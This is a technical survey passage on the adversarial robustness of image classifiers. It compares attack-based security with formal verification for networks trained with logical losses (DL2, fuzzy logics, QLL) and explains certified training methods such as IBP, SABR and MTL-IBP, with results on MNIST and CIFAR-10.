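| Strong classification | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Standard | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| Lipschitz | 86.6 | 93.1 |

Casadio and colleagues didn't verify an adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage would survive a proof.

### How robust adversarially trained networks are now

The usual benchmark for adversarial training is CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Researchers now compare networks on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. This is the same measure as constraint security when the property is classification robustness.

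*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 networks on this benchmark's leaderboard. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best network reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the same leaderboard, with robust accuracies ranging from 43.21% for a 2020 entry to 70.69% for a 2023 entry.

On a small network, the basic method achieves about the same robust accuracy as it did in 2017, though the attacks used to measure it differ. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% under AutoAttack for an 18-layer network trained with ten PGD steps per update. The best network on the leaderboard has 94 layers and is far wider, which fits an early finding by Mądry and colleagues that robust classification needs much larger networks than ordinary classification.

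Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 98 networks are on average 12.01 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% right. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design, since the average gap is 7.59 points when the networks are compared with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust networks average 93.65% accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98, but are still 5.85 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

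All these figures apply to one size of ball. For the 18-layer network, robust accuracy falls to 33.30% at ε = 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% that a network would get by giving every image the same label.

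## What attacks and proofs show about trained networks

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack can overstate how many balls are free of counterexamples, while verified satisfaction can understate it. Several studies of networks trained with logical losses report results from both attacks and proofs, and the gap is often very large.

### What each measure can establish

Random sampling misses rare failures. If counterexamples fill one millionth of the ball, 100 random points miss them 99.99% of the time. In the 2026 experiments of Flinkow and colleagues, MNIST networks with ordinary training gave the true class a logit of at least 0.7 at 99.9% of random points within 0.1 of the test images. Yet an attack found counterexamples near 80.7% of the images.

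A failed attack does not show whether the network satisfies the property throughout the ball, because the loss at the input the attack returns is only a lower bound on the largest loss in the ball, as Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan point out in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*.

A verifier can prove the property for a ball, disprove it by producing a counterexample, or run out of time. Let $P$ be the share of examples with a proof, $U$ the share left undecided, and $S$ the constraint security on the same examples. The true share $T$ of examples with the property throughout the ball then satisfies

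$$P \le T \le \min(S,\; P + U).$$

In the earlier example with four balls, $P$ and $U$ are both 25% and $S$ is 50%, so $T$ lies between 25% and 50%. If $S$ is high and $P$ is low, either the attack missed counterexamples or the verifier ran out of time. The share of disproved examples helps to show which, because the attack failed on every disproved example that survived it.

### DL2's results in 2019

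Fischer and colleagues trained networks to give the true class a high probability throughout a ball of radius 0.3 and compared them with networks trained only on cross-entropy. The table gives the percentages for each pair.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, DL2 | Security, ordinary | Security, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.56 | 99.60 | 0.00 | 99.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.56 | 92.93 | 0.00 | 99.91 |
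| CIFAR-10 | 92.18 | 92.18 | 0.00 | 99.95 |

The DL2 results, which taken literally show almost perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy, are inconsistent with the property that the paper describes. The printed threshold of 0.52 has to be read as a probability. Each ball includes the unaltered image at its centre, so a network that gives the true class a probability above 0.52 throughout the ball must classify that image correctly. The share of images that truly satisfy the property therefore cannot exceed the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the DL2 network misclassified 7.82% of the images, but the evaluation counted only 0.05% as violations, so at least 7.77% of the images passed even though the unaltered image was itself a counterexample. The same mismatch appears on Fashion-MNIST and, by a smaller amount, on MNIST.

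The attack on CIFAR-10 used only seven steps, but that doesn't fully explain the mismatch, because an attack that starts at a misclassified image needs no steps to find a violation. The experiment may have used a different threshold from the printed one, since a misclassified image can satisfy a threshold below 1/2. The evaluation may also have started from random points without checking the original image.

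The radius is another reason to doubt the 99.95% figure. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 equals 76.5/255, almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, a strong network from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, according to RobustBench. Some programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly 0.2 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, before adding the perturbation, so 0.3 would correspond to between 15/255 and 19/255. This reading doesn't fit Fischer and colleagues' definition of valid images, which have pixels between 0 and 1. Even if it were right, 99.95% would be far above the 22.29% that the 18-layer network in the previous section reached at 16/255.

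Any network is unlikely to satisfy the property near-perfectly, because the balls overlap. Suppose two images have pixels that all lie between 0.2 and 0.8. No pixel differs by more than 0.6, so the image halfway between them is within 0.3 of both. If the images belong to different classes, the property requires both classes to have a probability above 0.52 there, which is impossible. A collection of 10,000 photographs probably contains many such low-contrast pairs.

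The 2019 experiment does show that the DL2 loss changed the outcome of this particular attack. The effect was smaller for some other properties. For one that required the output for an image between two training images to be close to the corresponding mixture of their outputs, security rose from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST and from 21.24% to 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Comparing logics in 2024

Flinkow and colleagues repeated the approach with AutoPGD and with several fuzzy logics as well as DL2. For standard robustness on MNIST, with ε = 0.4 and an allowed change of 0.1 in each probability, security rose from 0.02% to 80.82% with DL2 and to 93.47% with a fuzzy comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, with ε = 0.2, it rose from 0.02% to 58.14% with DL2 and to 86.89% with the fuzzy comparison. These gains were smaller than those of 2019, and accuracy clearly fell.

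The ranking of the logics is less reliable than the gains over ordinary training. The attack maximises a logical loss, so the choice of logic affects the strength of the attack as well as the training. A network can score well because its logic produces a weak attack. Flinkow and colleagues also reported the epoch with the highest product of accuracy and security on the test set, which favours epochs in which the attack happened to do badly.

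Some networks satisfied a property in an unintended way. One CIFAR-10 property was "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, then dog is more probable than frog", and the other classes had similar rules. A network can satisfy such a rule by always giving "cat" a probability below 0.1, even for pictures of cats. The network trained with Łukasiewicz's logic reached 97.07% security this way, but its accuracy was 18.66%, compared with 62.83% for ordinary training. The network trained with DL2 avoided this shortcut, with 61.69% security and 65.54% accuracy.

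The paper's final experiment added formal proof. Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks to keep the true logit at or above 3 throughout a ball of radius 0.4 around each MNIST image. The attack found no counterexample for either the DL2 network or the fuzzy one, so both had 100% security. Marabou then had 30 seconds for each of 500 test images. The table gives the number of images with each result, for the radius used in training and for smaller ones:

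| ε | DL2 proved | DL2 disproved | DL2 undecided | Fuzzy proved | Fuzzy disproved | Fuzzy undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495 | 1 | 4 | 498 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 384 | 29 | 87 | 368 | 29 | 103 |
| 0.3 | 183 | 148 | 169 | 157 | 144 | 199 |
| 0.4 | 73 | 283 | 144 | 27 | 266 | 207 |

Flinkow and colleagues report 20.51% verified satisfaction for DL2 at ε = 0.4, but this figure excludes the images on which Marabou timed out. Of all 500 images, Marabou proved the property for 14.6% and disproved it for 56.6%. Timeouts therefore can't explain most of the gap between satisfaction under attack and verified satisfaction, since more than half of the balls contained a counterexample that the attack had missed.

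The network with ordinary training gives even stronger evidence that the attack misses violations. Marabou disproved the property for all 500 images at ε = 0.4, yet this network had 79.68% security. Flinkow and colleagues explain the high figure by noting that a network can satisfy the threshold trivially by giving every class a large logit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network didn't satisfy the property for any image in the verified sample. A better explanation would be that the loss is flat wherever the property holds, so the attack can't move away from a starting point that satisfies it.

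DL2 training still helped. At ε = 0.2, half the training radius, Marabou proved the property for 384 images after DL2 training and for only 3 after ordinary training. Training on a larger ball than the one to be verified provides a safety margin on the input instead of the output.

### MNIST in 2025

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and a stricter limit of 0.05 on the change in output. The table gives the percentages:

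| Measure | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.30 | 96.96 | 86.27 |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64 | 98.08 | 99.15 |
| Constraint security | 0.49 | 92.38 | 92.18 |

The DL2 network was 96.96% accurate, so it had not learned the trivial solution of giving the same output for every input. The search used 30 restarts, which made it more thorough than most of the searches described so far.

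Even so, 92.38% is an upper estimate. Flinkow and colleagues again selected the epoch with the best combination of test results, this time from the last ten, and they didn't try to prove the property. They explained in their 2024 paper that their tools couldn't verify standard robustness because it compares the outputs of two runs of the network. But one of those runs is on a fixed example, so its output is a known number, and Casadio and colleagues had already verified this property with Marabou, using raw scores instead of probabilities. Similar verification of the 2025 networks would show how much of the 92.38% can be proved.

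### Quantitative Linear Logic under attack and proof

The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues is the most informative so far because it tests every network with two attacks and a verifier, and repeats every training run with five random seeds. It compares QLL with DL2, the signed logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, and four fuzzy logics. It uses the same formula to define the property in training, attack and proof.

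The networks are deliberately small. Those for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have two convolutional layers, which apply four and eight small filters respectively across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. Flinkow and colleagues trained all networks for 100 epochs with the same settings, without tuning them separately for any logic. AutoPGD searched with 20 steps and two restarts on the two larger collections, and Marabou was limited to 30 seconds per image. Even with these limits, verification took almost nine days of computation, compared with less than four for training.

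Marabou checked a fixed random subset of the test images. The paper doesn't give the size of the subset, but almost all the percentages for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if five networks were each checked on 100 images. The attacks covered the whole test set, so differences of a few percentage points between the attack and proof results may come from the choice of images.

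The next table gives the average percentages for two properties on MNIST. Strong classification robustness uses a logit threshold of 0.7 and ε = 0.1, and classification robustness uses ε = 0.2.

| Property | Training | Security, own attack | Security, QLL attack | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classification | Ordinary | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 83.8 | 14.2 |
| Strong classification | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 46.6 | 29.2 |
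| Strong classification | Varnai and Dimarogonas | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Strong classification | QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| Classification | Ordinary | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Classification | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 63.2 | 26.4 |
| Classification | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Classification | Łukasiewicz | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Classification | Product | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
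| Classification | Yager | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Classification | Varnai and Dimarogonas | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| Classification | QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |

The result is clearest for the fuzzy logics. Networks trained with them survived more than 92% of attacks that used the same loss as training, but Marabou found a counterexample near at least 99.5% of the images. Timeouts explain almost none of the gap. Training with a fuzzy logic achieved practically nothing for this property, but a researcher who used only the matching attack would have reported a great success.

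The case of DL2 and strong classification robustness is less extreme. The proofs and timeouts put the true figure between 24.2% and 53.4% on the verified images, below the 62.7% security under QLL's stronger attack. That attack therefore probably missed some counterexamples too.

For QLL and classification robustness, the true figure is likely to be between 46% and 68%, with the upper limit coming from the attack. Across the five networks, the standard deviation is 23.2 percentage points for the proved share and 28.8 for the undecided share, but only 4.0 for security under attack. The networks therefore seem to be about equally robust, but Marabou seems to analyse some much faster than others. A longer time limit might reduce the spread. At half the radius, where Marabou decided almost every case, it proved the property for 88.2% of images, with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points.

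DL2's average of 10.4% on the same property is even less representative of a typical run. The standard deviation across its five networks is 21.6, which is possible with that average only if one network scored about 49%, as well as the average QLL network, and the other four scored close to zero.

On Fashion-MNIST, QLL also did much better on the property that the network must not confuse clothing with footwear within ε = 0.1. Marabou proved this for 97.4% of images at QLL's best setting, compared with 31.0% for DL2, 28.4% for the best setting of Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic and 19.0% for ordinary training. For classification robustness at ε = 0.2, QLL reached 23.2%, compared with 0% for both DL2 and Varnai and Dimarogonas's logic.

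The advantage is less clear on 340 photographs of dice. The networks had to recognise the visible faces, and one property required them to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. Marabou proved this for 14.7% of the test images after training with QLL, 10.6% with the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas and 6.2% with ordinary training. There were only 68 test images, and the difference between the two logics is smaller than their standard deviations of about 10 points. DL2 and the fuzzy logics did no better than ordinary training. For a simpler property, that the network never predicts both faces of a pair, the two signed logics did almost equally well at their best settings, with 82.9% for QLL and 82.4% for the other.

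Flinkow and colleagues state that QLL networks satisfied the property at substantially higher rates than those of any competing logic on every constraint in their main comparison. This is true for classification robustness and for clothing and footwear, but not for strong classification robustness, where QLL and the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas have identical results because they translate a single comparison in the same way.

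### Which explanations the experiments test

The experiments on strong classification robustness isolate one difference between the logics, which is that DL2 replaces negative losses with zero. With everything else equal, keeping the negative values raised the proved share from 24.2% to 93.4% on MNIST and from 15.2% to 99.0% on Fashion-MNIST. These increases are far larger than the variation between runs.

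It isn't yet known why negative values help so much. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the range of a signed loss matches cross-entropy better, and that its gradients don't vanish once the property holds, but their experiments don't separate these explanations. A third possibility is that a signed loss keeps rewarding a larger margin after the property holds, so the network acquires a safety margin that DL2 doesn't require. Using the signed loss only in the search, and DL2's loss in the weight update, could separate its effect on the search from its effect on the weights. A comparison with DL2's original search, which minimises $L(\neg\varphi)$, would also be informative.

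QLL's "and" approaches the maximum as its hardness grows, and Flinkow and colleagues also suspect that this closeness to ordinary logic helps. They call their evidence inconclusive, because the effect of the range may hide the effect of the connectives. The results at different hardness settings don't support the idea. On the clothing property, Marabou proved 97.4% at hardness 1, 90.4% at 2, 87.2% at 5 and 88.0% at 10. Hardness 1, where the connective is furthest from the maximum, did best, although the spread between runs is too wide to be sure of the order.

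The evidence on shadow-lifting, the requirement that improving any part improves the whole, is mixed. Flinkow and colleagues think the 2026 results confirm its importance, since the fuzzy logics generally did worst and most of them lack the property. But the product logic has the property and still had no more proofs of classification robustness than Gödel's logic, which lacks it. In their 2024 comparison, they had instead concluded that strong slopes matter more than shadow-lifting or other theoretical properties. The product logic's result fits this explanation, because its slopes become small when both parts are nearly false.

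To explain why QLL did better than the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas, Flinkow and colleagues compare the gradients of the two versions of "and". QLL's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the maximum's, while the other deviates strongly from it in some places. This is a plausible reason for the gap, but no experiment varies the gradient's direction while keeping the rest of the logic the same.

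Theory doesn't yet fully connect a network's loss to whether it satisfies the property. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, argue that DL2's central theorem has little bearing on a network during training, because it concerns a loss of exactly zero, which never occurs in practice. They prove instead that every value of the loss corresponds to a degree of provability in their logic. The proof covers only formulas without quantifiers, so it doesn't include the "for all" over the ball.

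Their criticism also does not address the main problem in the DL2 experiments. DL2's loss is often exactly zero. In the strong classification experiment, it was zero at every input returned by the attack that used DL2's own loss, and the theorem was correct about each of those inputs. The problem was generalising from the inputs the search found to all the inputs in the ball.

No one seems to have independently replicated the 2026 experiments yet. Capucci and colleagues describe the results as very encouraging but add no experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the experimental paper. In February 2026, before the QLL results appeared, Affeldt and colleagues considered it unclear which differentiable logic suits training best. The QLL experiments give a good reason to prefer signed losses to DL2's when the search maximises the loss, but they use tiny networks, and the paper describes them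 as purely demonstrative.

### The cost in accuracy

Training for a property usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered inputs, but the drop in accuracy varies greatly. The table compares each network with one trained in the ordinary way. For the 2026 study, the last column uses the attack with QLL's loss.

| Year | Data and property | Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Security (%) |
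|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CIFAR-10, true class above threshold, ε = 0.3 | DL2 | 0.0 | 99.95 |
| 2019 | Fashion-MNIST, Lipschitz, ε = 0.3 | DL2 | −11.7 | 98.64 |
| 2024 | MNIST, standard robustness, ε = 0.4 | DL2 | −6.2 | 80.82 |
| 2024 | Fashion-MNIST, standard robustness, ε = 0.2 | DL2 | −10.6 | 58.14 |
| 2024 | Fashion-MNIST, standard robustness, ε = 0.2 | Fuzzy | −14.6 | 86.89 |
| 2025 | MNIST, standard robustness, ε = 0.3 | DL2 | −2.3 | 92.38 |
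| 2025 | MNIST, standard robustness, ε = 0.3 | Fuzzy | −13.0 | 92.18 |
| 2026 | MNIST, classification robustness, ε = 0.2 | Gödel | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2026 | MNIST, classification robustness, ε = 0.2 | QLL | −1.5 | 67.8 |

If training for robustness doesn't reduce a network's accuracy, it may not have made the network much more robust. In 2026 the fuzzy logics left accuracy on MNIST almost unchanged because they hardly improved robustness. QLL's network, which was proved robust on a substantial share of examples, lost 1.5 points of accuracy. The unchanged accuracy in the 2019 robustness experiment and the inconsistency in its figures suggest that those networks were less robust than they appeared.

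The loss of accuracy also depends on details of training. In the 2024 comparison, training with a property about groups of similar traffic signs lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points, from 98.66%. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow and colleagues report a loss of 22 to 29 points for the same kind of property on the same collection of signs, but from a baseline of only 56.73%.

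Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarial robustness comes with lower accuracy, a result that Fischer and colleagues and Flinkow and colleagues both cite. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the same effect explains the accuracy lost in their own experiments. Others have seen the effect disappear as the training set grows, which would make it a consequence of limited data.

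For classification robustness, a conflict is certain if balls around examples of different classes overlap. With pixels between 0 and 1, the balls around any two images overlap once ε reaches 0.5, because both then contain the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5.

If training examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be correct throughout the ε-ball around every example, so the training data alone don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. One such classifier gives each input the class of the nearest training example. Any input $z$ in the ball around $x$ is within ε of $x$. An example $x'$ of another class is more than 2ε from $x$, so by the triangle inequality it is more than ε from $z$. The nearest example to $z$ therefore has the same class as $x$. In MNIST, images of two different digits almost always have some pixel that is nearly white in one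 and nearly black in the other, which puts them further apart than the 0.6 needed at ε = 0.3. This doesn't guarantee correct answers on new images, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent such a classifier.

The 2025 experiment also suggests that much of the accuracy loss is avoidable. The networks trained with DL2 and with the fuzzy logic had almost the same security on the same property, but one lost 2.3 points of accuracy and the other 13.0. If the attacks on the two networks were about equally strong, at least 10 of those 13 points came from the training method rather than the property.

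A property can raise accuracy if it adds information that the labels don't provide. Fischer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network with labels for only a fifth of the training images. On the unlabelled images, they required the total probability of each group of related classes, such as people or trees, to be either very small or very large. The share of test images that satisfied this requirement rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. They applied the requirement only to the images themselves, not to a ball around each one, so training involved no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

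## Training on a bound that no input can exceed

Part of the gap between attack results and proofs comes from the search used in training. It reports the violation at one input, which is never larger than the worst violation in the ball. Certified training instead minimises a number that is never smaller. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out the relation for a general loss, which for violations becomes

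$$\text{violation at the found input} \;\le\; \text{worst violation in the ball} \;\le\; \text{computed bound}.$$

With DL2's loss, a bound of zero proves the property throughout the ball, because the worst violation can't be negative. With cross-entropy, a bound below $\log 2$ proves that the prediction is correct throughout the ball.

### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. Albarghouthi gives the rules for the two main operations. A linear layer computes $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$. If each $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, then $y$ lies between

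$$b + \sum_i \min(w_il_i,\, w_iu_i) \quad \text{and} \quad b + \sum_i \max(w_il_i,\, w_iu_i).$$

The function $\max(0, x)$, usually called ReLU, never decreases as $x$ grows, so it maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

For the two-input classifier at ε = 0.2, the inputs lie in [0.3, 0.7] and [0, 0.4]. The term $2x_1$ lies in [0.6, 1.4] and $-x_2$ in [−0.4, 0], so the margin lies in [−0.1, 1.1]. Both bounds are exact, as they always are for an output of a single linear layer, because each input can take either extreme of its range independently of the others.

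A hidden layer changes this. Consider a network with two hidden units and the margin

$$m = h_1 - h_2, \qquad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 0.7).$$

In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2), the intervals are:

| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 0.7$ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
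| $h_1$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| $m$ | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The bound on the violation of $m \ge 0$ is therefore 0.1, so IBP fails to prove the property. The property does hold, because the true lowest margin is 0.1. IBP proves the property only up to ε = 0.075, although it holds up to ε = 0.15.

### Where the slack comes from

In this example, $h_1$ is smallest at (0.4, 0.3) and $h_2$ is largest at (0.6, 0.3). No input produces both values, but the intervals don't record which inputs they came from. This loss of information is clearest when two units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but for $x$ in [−1, 1] each unit has the interval [0, 1], so the difference gets the interval [−1, 1].

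More complex shapes keep some of this information. In a zonotope, which Albarghouthi also describes, each quantity is a sum of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on [−1, 1] becomes $0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2$, where $e_1$ is $x$ and $e_2$ covers the approximation error. The second unit has its own error variable, $e_3$. Subtracting one unit from the other cancels the shared part and leaves $0.25e_2 - 0.25e_3$, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], half the width of the interval result.

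Interval bounds get looser with depth. A layer that adds 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1 makes the intervals ten times as wide, and a ReLU then halves the width of an interval centred on zero, so the two together widen it fivefold. After six such layers the intervals are about 15,600 times as wide as at the input. Training with IBP therefore usually starts with ε = 0 and raises it gradually.

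A verifier can remove slack after training by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, it can consider the inputs where $x_1 + x_2 - 0.7$ is negative separately from the rest. The margin is $x_1 - x_2$ in the first case and $0.7 - 2x_2$ in the second. Both are linear and at least 0.1 in the ball, which proves the property. This technique is called branch and bound. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, so it is too slow to run at every training step.

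### Bounds for logical formulas

The same approach works for the violation loss of a formula. For a comparison $t \le t'$, the largest possible value of $\max(t - t', 0)$ follows from the upper end of the interval for $t - t'$. If the losses of φ and ψ never exceed $U$ and $V$ in the ball, then under DL2

$$L(\varphi \wedge \psi) \le U + V, \qquad L(\varphi \vee \psi) \le U \cdot V.$$

The second inequality needs losses that are never negative. If two losses each range from −3 to 1, the product of their upper bounds is 1, but the product of the losses can be as high as 9.

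Both rules add slack, because the two parts may reach their worst values at different inputs. For the earlier requirement $m \ge 0 \wedge m \le 1$, the sum of the bounds is 0.2, twice the worst violation. This slack is harmless when "φ and ψ" holds throughout the ball, because each part then holds too, and exact bounds for the parts would both be zero.

Slack in "or" is more serious. The statement $m \le 0.5 \vee m \ge 0.5$ is always true, but each alternative fails by up to 0.6 in the ball, so the product of the bounds is 0.36. The product is zero only if one of the alternatives holds throughout the ball, whereas the property allows different alternatives to hold at different inputs. Splitting the ball into squares a tenth as wide also helps here, reducing the largest bound to 0.0032, but the bound never reaches zero in a square that the line $m = 0.5$ crosses. If the alternatives overlap,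 as in $m \le 0.6 \vee m \ge 0.4$, the bound is zero in every one of these squares, which proves the property.

For other logics, upper bounds on the losses of a formula's parts give an upper bound on the loss of the whole, as long as a connective's value never decreases when a part's loss increases. The log-sum-exp connectives of QLL have this property, but the weighted average of Varnai and Dimarogonas doesn't. Improving one part can make that average worse, so a certified version would need a separate analysis.

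Under DL2, an upper bound on the violation stays positive until the proof succeeds. Training therefore doesn't stop while counterexamples remain, as it can when a search misses them all, but it may keep changing a network that satisfies the property but hasn't yet been proved to.

### Why the loosest bound often trains best

In the two-unit example, lowering the constant in $h_2$ from −0.7 to −0.9 makes that unit zero throughout the ball. The true lowest margin is still 0.1, but the interval bound is now exact and proves the property. Training on interval bounds rewards such changes. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) cite earlier evidence that IBP switches off units to make its bounds more precise. Switching off units can also waste a network's capacity.

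Tighter bounds have often trained worse networks, although one would expect them to avoid this waste. Mao and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. Lee and colleagues found that tighter bounds make the training loss less smooth, and Jovanović and colleagues found that the loss can jump and is more sensitive to the weights. A jump can arise in one common linear method, which bounds ReLU from below by either the line 0 or the line $x$, whichever fits the interval better. For the interval [−1, 0.99] it chooses 0, and for [−1, 1.01] it chooses $x$, whose lowest value is −1. A tiny change in a weight can therefore move the lower bound from 0 to −1. Interval bounds contain only sums, products with constants, maxima and minima, so they change continuously with the weights.

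The advantage of loose bounds depends on the size of the ball. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. In Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it certified more images than IBP at ε = 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found a similar pattern in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), where they let an optimiser choose how much of the linear bound to keep at the end of training. Keeping more helped at the smaller radius, but almost pure interval bounds were essential at the larger one.

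### Mixing a search with a bound

The search underestimates the worst violation and IBP overestimates it, so recent methods combine them.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses PGD to find a bad input, then applies IBP to a small box around that input, shifted if necessary to stay inside the ball. For the two-input classifier at ε = 0.2, PGD with a step size of 0.03 stopped at (0.32, 0.38), where the violation is 0.04. A box of radius 0.02 around this point reaches the corner (0.3, 0.4), so SABR's loss is 0.1, the true maximum. In the network that subtracts two copies of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, a box of radius 0.1 around 0.9 gives the interval [−0.2, 0.2] instead of [−1, 1]. However, a zero loss proves the property only inside the small box.

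MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, both from 2024, mix the two estimates with a weight α between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP averages the losses:

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot (\text{loss at the found input}) + \alpha \cdot (\text{IBP bound on the loss}).$$

CC-IBP averages the margins and then computes the loss. Suppose there are two classes, the margin is 1 at the input the search found, the interval bound on the margin is −3, and α = 0.5. CC-IBP uses a margin of −1, which has a cross-entropy of 1.31. MTL-IBP averages the losses 0.31 and 3.05, which gives 1.68. De Palma calls such losses *expressive*, meaning that they rise continuously from the search's estimate to the full bound as α goes from 0 to 1.

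A mixed loss may be smaller than the true worst loss, so it isn't itself a bound. But if MTL-IBP uses a loss that is never negative and the mixed loss is $v$, the IBP bound can't exceed $v/\alpha$. With DL2's loss and any positive α, a mixed loss of zero therefore proves the property. CC-IBP doesn't guarantee this, because a large margin at the found input can outweigh a negative bound on the margin.

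In practice α is often so small that $v/\alpha$ is useless, and a verifier has to supply the proof after training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 in a related method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. As α fell, accuracy rose on both unaltered and attacked images. The share of images with a proof also rose at first, but then dropped sharply. A small α is enough to keep the network simple for the verifier, and a larger one restricts the network unnecessarily.

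Measurements by Mao and colleagues support this explanation. They compared the width of the exact output range with that of the IBP interval, using a locally linear version of each network. At small radii, the networks with the most slack had the highest certified accuracy. At larger radii, the relation was unclear, and all the networks had less slack.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the usual name for verified satisfaction of classification robustness. To compare methods fairly, Mao and colleagues built the library CTBench and retrained the main ones on the same seven-layer network. Two newer methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to imitate. De Palma's CC-Dist matches the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, matches its class probabilities. The table gives percentages of test images:

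| Method | Source | Clean, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Mao and colleagues | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 |
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
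| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

The zeros for PGD training come from only ten images, and the verifier found no proof for any of them within 1,000 seconds. De Palma checked 500 images for two similar networks and found proofs for 1.2% at the smaller radius and none at the larger. Proofs are much easier for SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, because its design ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input.

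Certified training nearly closes the gap between attacks and proofs. At ε = 2/255, the IBP network withstood attack on 56.10% of images and had a proof for 55.99%, so at most about 0.1% remain undecided. The gap for MTL-IBP is 3.3 points. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT reaches 93.98% certified accuracy. The average QLL network, trained with a search, had proofs for 46% of images at the smaller radius of 0.2, but the QLL networks were far smaller and the verifier had only 30 seconds per image.

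Certified training lowers accuracy. The same seven-layer network classifies 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training, but only about 54% after certified training at 8/255. The best certified accuracy at this radius is 40.39%, which is also little more than half of the 75.28% that the best network on RobustBench reaches under attack.

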